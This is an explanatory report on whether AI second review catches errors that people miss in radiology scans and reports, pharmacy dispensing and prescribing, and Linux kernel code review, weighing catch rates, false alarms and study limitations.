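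At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram in the trial. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the present system. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

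EDITH could answer some of the questions MASAI left open. It will include more than six times as many women. British women are also screened every three years, compared with every one and a half to two years in Sweden, so more interval cancers will have time to appear. With several times MASAI's 175 interval cancers, researchers could much more easily tell a real 12% reduction from chance.

Other randomised trials are under way in Norway and Australia, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Several Swedish and Danish screening programmes have adopted AI without waiting for the results, largely because they have too few radiologists.

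## Does AI review help with other scans and with written reports?

Outside breast screening, AI checks have found missed tumours, brain bleeds, blood clots and fractures, and language models can find many mistakes in the wording of radiologists' reports. But researchers have seldom tested these checks in live use, and there is little evidence on whether patients benefit.

A screening mammogram is meant to check only for possible breast cancer, but a chest X-ray can show a lung tumour, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. Usually only one radiologist reads the X-ray, sometimes after a trainee has drafted the report. There is no later screening round to reveal what that radiologist missed, so hospitals rarely know their own error rates. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 emergency CT and MRI reports drafted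 by trainees, and 56 of those disagreements could have changed the patient's treatment.

### Chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool et al., 2024) tested a commercial service that checks chest X-rays after a radiologist has signed the report. One program looks for seven kinds of abnormality in the image, and another extracts the findings from the report's text. If the first program detects an abnormality that the report doesn't mention, the service records a disagreement.

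The service's findings differed from 5,289 of 25,104 reports (21.1%) from two Dutch hospitals. A radiologist employed by Oxipit, the company that sells the service, reviewed all 5,289 and sent 47 to radiologists at the hospitals, who confirmed 35 as relevant misses, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. The misses were 25 lung nodules, six small collapsed lungs and four cases of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. One of the nodules was a metastasis in a woman with ovarian cancer whose X-ray had been reported as "normal".

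The service therefore produced about 151 disagreements for each confirmed miss. Without the company's radiologist, hospital staff would have had to review all of them, and fewer than one in 100 would have been worth their time. Because the radiologist filtered the disagreements first, three out of four of those that reached hospital staff were worth reviewing.

The filtering radiologist spent about three seconds on each of the 5,289 disagreements, less than five hours in total. False alarms can take much longer in ordinary work. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which a false alarm about a brain bleed added a median of 74 seconds to the reading time. At 74 seconds each, the disagreements would have taken about 109 hours.

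Three seconds is enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but the filtering radiologist couldn't see earlier images and may also have dismissed some findings that really had been missed. Nobody checked the 5,242 rejected cases or reread the X-rays without a disagreement, so the share of missed findings that were caught is unknown.

Some disagreements came from the report's wording. In a sample of 529 disputed reports, 18% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software couldn't match to specific findings. The service also can't catch the error when a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, because it only checks for findings that the report leaves out.

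A check with a narrower target raised far fewer false alarms. Topff and colleagues cite a 2023 study led by Cavallo, in which software looked for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended 34 of the reports. That is one correction for every 566 scans, similar to the Dutch study's one for every 717 X-rays. But the software raised only about 1.5 alarms for each correction, compared with 151 in the Dutch study. The narrow target probably explains only part of the difference, since nodules are also easier to see on CT.

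Topff and colleagues used old X-rays, so the findings came too late to affect the original decisions. A live service would have to report a missed collapsed lung within hours to be of much use.

### Spinal tumours on earlier scans

Researchers can also look for misses by checking the earlier scans of patients who have since been diagnosed. In *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, Fritzsche, Kara-Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 265 patients whose CT report mentioned a malignant spinal lesion but whose earlier CT report did not. Software from the German company Floy flagged something on the earlier scans of 200 of these patients. After a radiologist reviewed those scans, the researchers kept 37 cases in which the software had marked the lesion described in the later report.

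They excluded the other 163 from the outcome analysis. In 85, the software had marked a different place from where the later lesion was found, and in 25 it had marked a benign or degenerative change. In another 43, the later lesion was itself indeterminate, harmless, diffuse or unchanged. The last ten had technical problems or later findings that made an earlier miss implausible.

The radiologist could see 25 of the 37 lesions on the earlier scans without the software's help. These 25 are the best evidence for a second review, because a radiologist alerted to them would probably have recognised them. The software marked the other 12 an average of 228 days before a report mentioned them, but a radiologist might have dismissed those alerts in practice because the lesions were not visible unaided.

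A sample like this can show that the software sometimes marks a real tumour missing from the report, but not how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary use, because every patient later received a report of a malignant lesion. The figure of 37 out of 265 isn't a catch rate either, since some of the lesions may not have been there at the time of the earlier scan. Some diagnoses are also uncertain, because 15 of the 37 patients had no later follow-up to confirm them. All the researchers work for Floy.

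### Brain bleeds

To measure both catches and false alarms, researchers need a series of ordinary patients, including those without the disease. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used 3,902 head CT scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. A first reader, usually a trainee, had reported each scan, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days. The first readers had missed the brain bleed in 24 of the 176 patients who had one.

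The table compares two of the programs, one from Aidoc and one from a company that asked to remain anonymous. It omits the third program because its published counts conflict. The values of φ are calculated from the counts for the two programs shown.

| | Anonymous program | Aidoc |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for all bleeds | 64% | 90% |
| First reader's misses caught | 3 of 24 (13%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
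| False alarms | 94 | 39 |
| φ with the first reader | 0.42 | 0.26 |

If the anonymous program's misses had been independent of the first reader's, it would have caught about 15 of the 24 missed bleeds instead of three. An alarm triggered whenever this program disagreed with the first reader would also have had a very low positive predictive value, with possibly only 3% of alarms identifying a missed bleed. With Aidoc's program, at least 30% of alarms would have identified one.

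Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the first reader and Aidoc's program together would have found 96.0% of the bleeds, about as many as the second radiologist (95.5%). This assumes the reader would accept every correct alarm and dismiss every false one. The true rates may also be lower, because the researchers re-examined only scans that at least one person or program had flagged. A bleed that none of them flagged would count as a normal scan.

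If a senior radiologist rereads every scan, the main benefit of AI may be speed. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, the AI flagged six of the 12 bleeds that trainees had missed and raised 101 false alarms. The senior radiologists had caught every bleed the AI flagged, so the AI could help only by alerting doctors sooner.

A prospective study at several hospitals, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, reports that the AI flagged all 12 bleeds that radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed. The lack of shared misses is unsurprising, because the AI missed only about 4% of all bleeds. Even if the errors were independent, only about 0.5 shared misses would be expected. The radiologists had AI assistance, so they may also have seen and dismissed some of the 12 correct alarms.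 The AI wrongly flagged 12.7% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.2% for the radiologists.

### Fractures and blood clots in everyday practice

Even a very accurate AI may add little if radiologists can choose whether to use it. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared two periods at an emergency department in Budapest. Radiologists detected 89% of fractures without AI and 90% when they could consult it while writing their reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

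In the second period, radiologists missed 57 of 567 fractures, all of which the AI had detected, according to the published counts. If the hospital had required a second look whenever the AI detected a fracture that the radiologist had not reported, the counts imply that there would have been 88 alarms, of which 57 (65%) would have been correct. This positive predictive value is high partly because 42% of the patients had fractures. The benefit per patient would be smaller than the 57 missed fractures suggest, because radiologists had found at least one fracture in all but about 20 of the 405 patients who had any.

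Radiologists are more likely to overlook something they aren't looking for, such as a blood clot in the lungs on a scan meant to show a tumour. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Pulmonary Embolism* cites a study of cancer patients in which radiologists had found only 16 of 75 such clots. Aidoc's software found 68, so it must have caught at least 52 (88%) of the 59 that the radiologists missed.

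A hospital in Dublin put Aidoc's clot-detection software into routine use in 2023. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) shows that reports of unexpected clots rose from 17 in 4,888 scans (0.35%) to 35 in 5,523 (0.63%). The software correctly flagged 21 of the 35 and raised six false alarms, giving it a positive predictive value of 78%. It alerted a trainee soon after the scan, so it was not strictly checking a finished decision.

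At the earlier rate, the hospital would have found about 19 clots in the second period, 16 fewer than it did. The alerts could account for the whole increase only if radiologists would otherwise have missed most of the 21 flagged clots. O'Herlihy and colleagues suggest that having the software may also have made radiologists look more carefully. The software never analysed 21% of the eligible scans, largely because the hospital's system didn't send it the right images, and three of the 35 clots were on those scans.

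It is uncertain how many of the extra clots needed treatment. Most of the increase was in segmental arteries, which are smaller branches. The number of clots found there rose from four to 23. Doctors changed the treatment of 77% of all patients with an unexpected clot, usually by starting or increasing blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study in which most clots that radiologists had missed shrank or disappeared without treatment, but nearly a quarter of the patients had a growing clot or a new one.

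Extra findings can also be false. In *Worthwhile or Not*, a study of routine brain MRI, the original reports had missed 67 of 71 possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and the AI found 63 of those 67. Expert readers thought 34 of the 63 were unlikely to be aneurysms, and most of the 63 measured only two to four millimetres. A catch rate of 94% can therefore greatly overstate the benefit to patients.

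### Mistakes in the written report

A radiologist can read a scan correctly and still write "left" instead of "right". Language models can look for such mistakes by comparing parts of a report, such as the detailed findings and the conclusion. They can't find a tumour the report doesn't mention unless they also have information from the image.

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3 to check 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital, all of which senior radiologists had already reviewed. Two other senior radiologists found errors in 4.6% of the reports. The model detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained errors, which implies only about 490 false alarms.

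Results were much less favourable for American reports. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that only 6% of alarms were correct when a model checked 1,000 reports in a single step. They then divided the work into three steps, in which a small model extracted the findings and conclusion, a larger one listed possible errors, and the larger one re-examined each possible error. This raised the share of correct alarms to 16% and cut the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88. The three-step version found 14 reports with real errors, compared with 12 for the single step.

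Errors were rarer in the American reports, but this explains only a small part of the gap. At an error rate of 1.4%, the model in the Chinese study would still have had a positive predictive value of about 72% if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The definition of an error probably matters too. Wang and colleagues counted typing and numbering mistakes, which are easy to verify, while Kim and colleagues concentrated on findings that were missing, added or contradictory. Many of the false alarms in Kim's study came from statements that only seemed to conflict, such as a description of a liver with a normal overall shape that also contained lesions. Kim and colleagues reviewed only the reports that the models flagged, so the share of errors the models detected is unknown.

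Union Hospital in Wuhan has used a report checker in everyday work. It checks each report within seconds of submission and shows the radiologist a pop-up if it finds an error. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error rate fell from 4.19% in the year before the hospital introduced the checker to 0.85% in the following 16 months. Most of these errors were spelling mistakes.

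The fall may overstate the benefit. Pan and colleagues didn't have enough staff to check all 1.4 million reports by hand, so the counts seem to come from the software. If so, they leave out any errors it can't detect, and the rate would fall whenever radiologists did what the pop-up suggested. The study also had no comparison group. In a separate test on 1,000 reports that people had checked, the software detected 86% of errors, and 88% of its alarms were correct. But those reports contained 506 errors, a much higher rate than in ordinary reports, so the share of correct alarms would probably be lower in everyday use.

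### Confusing left and right

Side errors are rare but can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong part of the body. In Wuhan, the recorded rate of these errors fell from 6.4 to 2.4 per 10,000 reports after the checker came into use. In the test on 1,000 reports, the checker caught 27 of 35 side errors (77%).

Newer language models can do better. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on errors that radiologists had made in ordinary work. The best, DeepSeek-R1, detected 96% of 202 location errors and 89% of all errors. It wrongly flagged three of 100 error-free reports. The researchers excluded errors that required another look at the images, so these figures apply only to mistakes in the text.

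OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did much worse with a basic prompt. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) put one error into each of 1,024 reports, and GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors. It detected 82% of misplaced findings in CT reports but only 49% in MRI reports. Some of these errors may have been impossible to find from the text. If a report mentions a tumour's side only once, and that side is wrong, nothing else in the report contradicts it. The test included no error-free reports, so it can't show how many false alarms the model would raise.

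False alarms were a serious problem with earlier side checkers. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial tool that was right about only 36% of the 898 reports it flagged. A newer generative AI system judged 97.4% of the same cases correctly from the text, and 98.3% when it could also query the image.

A language model can also check a report using scores from a separate AI that reads the image. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), the language model receives the report and a score for each disease. It looks for an omission if a disease scores at least 0.6 but isn't reported as present, and for a contradiction if a disease scores 0.2 or less but is reported as present. This system can find a missed disease that a text-only checker can't, but only if the image-reading AI has given that disease a high score.

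## Does AI checking prevent medication errors?

In tests, pharmacists find more errors with AI help, but there is little evidence so far that fewer errors reach patients. Most of the tests used photographs of pills, written cases or old prescriptions, so the pharmacists' decisions couldn't affect patients. Amazon Pharmacy tried its software in live work, but the published result counts mistakes that staff are supposed to catch before patients receive their instructions. A trial at clinics in Kenya followed patients for two weeks after each visit and found no clear difference in their outcomes.

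The two checks that pharmacists make need different software. For the accuracy check, an AI needs a picture of the medicine and the drug code on the prescription. For the clinical check, it needs patient details such as the diagnosis, age and other medicines. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and the pharmacy fills the prescription exactly as written, even a perfect pill-recognition system will not catch the error.

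### How often pharmacies make dispensing errors

Published error rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, probably because researchers count errors in different ways. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 2.4 errors per 100 prescriptions in community pharmacies. The most common errors are wrong ingredients, wrong strengths and labelling mistakes. A systematic review cited in Yu's *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* found an average worldwide rate of 1.6%, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 33.3%.

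The lowest figures come from Yu's study of a large Taiwanese hospital, where staff reported 968 dispensing errors in 15.4 million medication orders (0.0063%) in the first 11 months of 2017. The count comes from the hospital's incident database, which contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so rechecking every filled prescription would find more mistakes. At least 97% of the reports were classed as "no error", meaning that something could have led to an error but didn't.

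The hospital's rate later fell to 0.0014% without any AI, after it installed computerised medicine cabinets, barcode scanning and drawers that unlock only if they hold the medicine on the label. The study had no comparison group, and a change in reporting habits could explain part of the fall. But a locked drawer can stop someone from picking the wrong medicine, which leaves fewer errors for an AI to find.

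### How software recognises a pill

Researchers at the University of Michigan built a pill-recognition system using about 433,000 photographs from a mail-order pharmacy. At the pharmacy, a robot counts tablets or capsules into a vial, labels it and photographs the contents before putting on the cap. The researchers trained a neural network on these photographs to predict the National Drug Code, a number that identifies the product. If the predicted code differs from the one on the prescription, the system flags the fill for rejection.

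To estimate the network's uncertainty, the researchers run it 50 times on each photograph, randomly switching off some of its connections each time. The system averages the 50 sets of probabilities and chooses the code with the highest average. The more the results vary between runs, the higher the uncertainty. This method can't reveal every mistake, because all 50 runs may confuse the same two pills.

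Pharmacists see a display that compares the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet) with the prescribed product. A green tick marks a match and a red cross a mismatch. Some also see a histogram of the 50 results, which shows a single green peak if the network's confidence is high and a flat, multicoloured spread if it is low. The review *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026) describes the focus groups behind this design, in which pharmacists asked for tick marks, confidence scores and pictures of pills that the AI might confuse.

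The network identified the right code in 98.46% of photographs, but it can recognize only 352 codes, all for tablets and capsules. The number of training photographs per code ranged from three to thousands. The network also doesn't check the number of pills or the directions on the label.

Even at this accuracy, false alarms could far outnumber the errors caught. If the network misidentifies 1.54% of correctly filled prescriptions, it raises about 150 false alarms per 10,000. At the 1.5% error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, 150 of those 10,000 prescriptions would be wrong, so about half of the alarms would be correct. At the Taiwanese hospital's 2017 rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would be wrong, and there would be about 240 false alarms for each real error.

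### What pharmacists do with right and wrong advice

Lester and colleagues tested how this advice affects pharmacists' decisions. Thirty American pharmacists each judged 100 photographed fills without AI and 100 with it, in random order. Half the pharmacists saw only the ticks and crosses, while the other half also saw the histogram. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would make many mistakes.

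The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. Without AI they received no advice, so the first column repeats their results for wrong and right fills.

| | No AI | AI, no confidence shown | AI, confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fill, AI rightly advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong fill, AI wrongly advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right fill, AI rightly advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
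| Right fill, AI wrongly advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Overall, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without AI, 94.2% with the simple display and 93.1% with the histogram. They did better with AI even though its advice was wrong nearly one time in five.

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing pharmacists a histogram of the AI's confidence protects them from advice to accept a wrong fill, but the evidence is thin. Each pharmacist received such advice only twice, and they made the right decision 25 times out of 30 with the histogram and 23 times out of 30 without it.

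The histogram may also have made pharmacists more cautious. Those who saw it rejected more of the wrong fills, but also more of the right fills that the AI had advised accepting. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because they rejected fewer right fills when the AI wrongly advised rejection. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since each had only 15 pharmacists and those who saw the histogram were younger on average and more often worked in hospitals. The trials without AI also used different photographs, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

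The displays compare differently at the AI's ordinary accuracy. Suppose 150 of 10,000 fills are wrong, the AI gives the right advice on nearly all of those, and pharmacists respond as they did in the experiment. Without AI, they would miss about 28 wrong fills and reject 532 right ones. With the simple display, they would miss about 12 and reject 106. With the histogram, they would miss 6 and reject 593. For each additional error caught by using the histogram instead of the simple display, a pharmacy would have to recheck about 75 more correct prescriptions. That may be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but perhaps not for every prescription.

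Showing the AI's confidence as a histogram seemed to save time. When the AI correctly advised rejection, pharmacists took an average of 5.4 seconds with the histogram and 6.3 with the simple display. When it wrongly advised rejection, they took 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. Pharmacists were also faster with the histogram than without AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. The simple display never made them faster than working without AI.

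Eye-tracking data from the same experiment are somewhat at odds with this. Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists who saw the histogram spent longer looking at the original pill images than those who didn't. Pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their glances at the AI's displays, but they looked at the photograph of the filled vial as many times as they did without AI.

### An alarm after the pharmacist decides

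In that experiment, the pharmacists saw the AI's advice while they were deciding. Kim and colleagues later tested a true second review with 50 pharmacists. Each judged 100 fills with advice from the start, 100 with an alarm that appeared only if the AI disagreed with their decision, and 100 without AI. The alarm showed the disagreement and prompted them to confirm or change their answer.

This trial could show whether an alarm after the decision corrects more errors than it causes. Its primary outcomes included accuracy and reaction time, according to a copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2024). The researchers posted results to the registry in November 2025, but Kim and colleagues' September 2026 paper covers only trust, which fell most when an alarm wrongly challenged a correct decision.

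Even good accuracy results would need cautious interpretation, because after every fill with AI, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right. Pharmacists at work seldom get such feedback, so they have less chance to learn when an alarm deserves attention. The registry entry, University of Michigan's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, also lists 68 participants, 18 more than the paper reports.

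### Three ways to screen a prescription

Software for the clinical check can use fixed rules, compare a prescription with past ones, or read it with a language model. The oldest systems use fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert if a patient on the blood thinner warfarin is prescribed ibuprofen, because the combination can cause bleeding. Such rules are easy to understand and check, but somebody has to write each one, and a rule that ignores the patient's circumstances may raise many irrelevant alerts.

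MedAware and MedGuard use outlier detection, which flags prescriptions that differ from what doctors usually order for similar patients. For example, if nearly everyone who receives a certain diabetes drug has a diagnosis of diabetes, the software may flag a prescription for someone without that diagnosis. This method can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. But it can also flag an unusual prescription that is right for the patient, and it can miss a mistake that many doctors make because that mistake looks normal.

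A language model can compare a diagnosis written in ordinary words with a drug's official leaflet. It can also give reasons for flagging a prescription, but it may cite a drug interaction that doesn't exist or misstate a dose.

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a senior pharmacist with a rule-based system that doctors and pharmacists had maintained for over 20 years. On real prescriptions, the pharmacist found 45.9% of the errors and the rules found 67.6%. The rules also raised many false alarms, while none of the pharmacist's objections counted as one.

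That perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the same pharmacist produced the list of true errors by reviewing the prescriptions again with information retrieved from the researchers' drug database. People are unlikely to overrule their own objections. The list could also favour any AI that uses the same database, because errors the database doesn't cover were less likely to be listed.

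Tests on artificial cases are even weaker evidence about everyday work. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), language models outperformed pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions, but the cases came from textbooks and such cases tend to be tidier than real records. *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* describes a program from Zimbabwe that flagged inconsistent prescriptions with 83% accuracy, but its developers used simulated data that left out the patient's age and sex.

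### A test on 213 outpatient prescriptions

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 213 real prescriptions from a teaching hospital in Shanghai and an independent list of the errors in them. To make the list, two experienced pharmacists who didn't know the test results judged each prescription separately, and a more senior colleague settled disagreements. They found 62 inappropriate prescriptions.

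The AI was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that ran on the hospital's own server. For each drug on a prescription, the system looked up the official leaflet by drug code and gave the model the relevant passages. Two junior pharmacists then judged each prescription, one without AI and the other with the AI's warnings on screen, and they swapped roles after two weeks.

| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
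|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found, out of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged, out of 151 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | 15 to 30 seconds | 1.12 minutes |

With AI, the pharmacists missed one inappropriate prescription instead of 28 and took about half as long. They dismissed 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms, so their accuracy (97.2%) was higher than the AI's (93.0%). The pharmacists' times don't include the AI's processing, which was done in advance.

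With the AI's warnings, the pharmacists flagged 66 prescriptions, all of which the AI had already flagged, and raised no objections to the other 136. This did no harm because the AI had missed nothing, but the study therefore can't show whether pharmacists would catch an error that the AI missed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved came from concentrating on flagged prescriptions, and that busy pharmacists might look too briefly at the rest.

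The warnings appeared before the pharmacists decided, so this wasn't a second review, but the counts suggest how one might have worked. If the hospital had shown a warning only after a pharmacist approved a prescription that the AI considered inappropriate, the AI would have flagged all 28 inappropriate prescriptions that the pharmacists missed and at most 15 appropriate ones. At least 65% of the warnings would have been correct.

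In most places, a smaller share of the AI's alarms would be correct, because fewer prescriptions would be inappropriate than the 29% in this sample. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share would fall from about 80% to 53% if 10% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and to 35% if 5% were.

The system was also suited to these kinds of errors. In 51 of the 62 prescriptions, the drug didn't match the patient's recorded diagnosis. A mismatch can be a dangerous mistake, but it can also occur because the doctor forgot to record a diagnosis or had a good reason to prescribe the drug for a use not listed in its leaflet. Eleven prescriptions had a dosing problem, five duplicated a treatment, and some had more than one problem.

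The sample contained no significant drug interactions or confirmed contraindications (reasons why a particular patient shouldn't take a drug), so the study could not measure how well the AI detects them. Without the leaflets, the model made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions. With the leaflets, the number fell to 10, but eight of those involved false statements about drug interactions, which is some reason for concern.

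The two pharmacists in the study had only one to two years of experience, so more experienced pharmacists might gain less. The review was also retrospective, so it couldn't protect the patients whose prescriptions it covered.

### Harder cases

A 2025 study led by Ong, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, had more modest results. It used 40 written cases from 16 medical specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists working with a language model that could look up reference material found 61% of the errors, and 57% of the problems they reported were real.

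Pharmacists using the model did better than pharmacists alone or the model alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone. But they missed nearly four errors in ten, compared with one in 62 in Shanghai. The type of error probably explains much of this difference, since a drug's leaflet often shows whether it matches a diagnosis but can't resolve every problem in a complicated hospital case.

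### Dosing directions at Amazon Pharmacy

A patient can receive the right drug and still take it wrongly if the label says "daily" instead of "weekly". Pharmacies have to turn a doctor's note into clear directions, and can make typing mistakes when they do. *An AI "Copilot" Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* (Waikar, 2025) describes MEDIC, a language model that researchers from Stanford and Amazon developed for this task.

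Standard language models initially made more errors than the rule-based methods that pharmacies already used. The researchers therefore trained a model called MEDIC on 1,000 directions annotated by experts and added safeguards based on pharmacy guidelines. A broader model trained on 1.5 million prescriptions matched pharmacists' wording more closely than MEDIC did. But when pharmacists checked for clinical errors, they found 50% to 400% more from the other language models than from MEDIC.

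In Amazon Pharmacy's live system, MEDIC reduced near-misses by about 33%. A near-miss is a mistake, such as a typing error or missing detail, that a pharmacist's audit should catch before the patient receives the directions. The researchers use near-misses as a stand-in for errors that reach patients. This is reasonable if pharmacists catch the same share of mistakes as before. If they come to trust MEDIC and check less carefully, near-misses could fall while more mistakes reach patients.

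MEDIC also reverses the usual order of a second review, because the software proposes the directions and a person checks them. The result shows that AI can reduce the number of mistakes pharmacists have to find, but it doesn't show that AI catches errors in pharmacists' own work.

### Errors and patients in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a system that reviews the clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan during a patient's visit. In an early version, clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four kinds of feedback, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. A later version runs automatically and shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one.

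This is close to a second review, because the AI responds to what the clinician has entered and can still change. The AI may also influence decisions the clinician is still making. It checks the whole visit, not just medication.

A study of 40,000 visits at Penda's clinics linked fewer diagnostic and treatment errors to a tool almost identical to AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and reports a later randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

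Experienced Kenyan doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits to judge the quality of clinicians' decisions. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care.

AI did not clearly improve prescribing. Clinicians with AI were about as likely as those without it to use antibiotics correctly and to prescribe malaria drugs incorrectly, though the confidence intervals were wide enough to include large effects in either direction. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI, which was more than the $0.04 that the language model cost. The researchers hadn't planned the spending comparison in advance, and lower spending doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians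 chose antibiotics better.

Patients' health didn't clearly improve either. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate reversed, with the odds of failure 23% lower with AI. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the AI may have prevented some failures or none. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per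 1,000 patients.

The clinicians' response to the warnings may have limited the benefit. Doctors reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the AI's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewing doctors considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. Later calculations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

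## Does AI code review stop bugs that people miss?

In tests on open-source projects, the best AI reviewers found between half and two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. It is much less clear how many failures this prevents, because most studies count comments or known bugs instead of crashes and outages.

### How an AI reviewer works

Human code reviewers read a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. An AI reviewer gets the same diff, the author's description of the change, and usually a copy of the whole program. It looks up the surrounding code, lists possible problems, drops those it rates as weak or unimportant, and posts the rest as comments. The author or another person then decides what to do about each comment.

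Sashiko, the AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, monitors the mailing lists where developers send their changes. It reviews each change in several stages, which cover areas such as overall design, security, the handling of memory and other resources, and possible interference between parts of the program that run at the same time. Its instructions include notes on particular parts of the kernel.

Sashiko also reads the code around a change, so it may report bugs that the change didn't introduce, as *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) points out. Such a report can be useful, but it doesn't correct an error in the decision under review.

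### What Sashiko's 53% measures

Kernel developers who fix a bug often add a line beginning "Fixes:", which names the earlier change that introduced it. The developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for Linux kernel changes, used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports that Sashiko found 53% of them using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier.

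Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the 53% is an estimate of the share of missed bugs that Sashiko can catch. The sample leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which may be harder to find. But it also includes some build failures and performance problems that are nearly impossible to spot by reading code, so no reviewer could have found all 1,000. Gushchin, who works for Google, doesn't say whether the team used the same bugs to improve Sashiko's instructions. If it did, the catch rate on new bugs would probably be lower.

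The test can't measure false alarms, because every change in it contained a bug. A program that flagged every line of every change would have scored 100%. Measuring false alarms requires changes known to be correct, and Gushchin asked other developers to help put together a set of them. Gushchin read some of Sashiko's reviews and judged that it was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. A kernel maintainer replied in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that the false alarm rate needed to come down.

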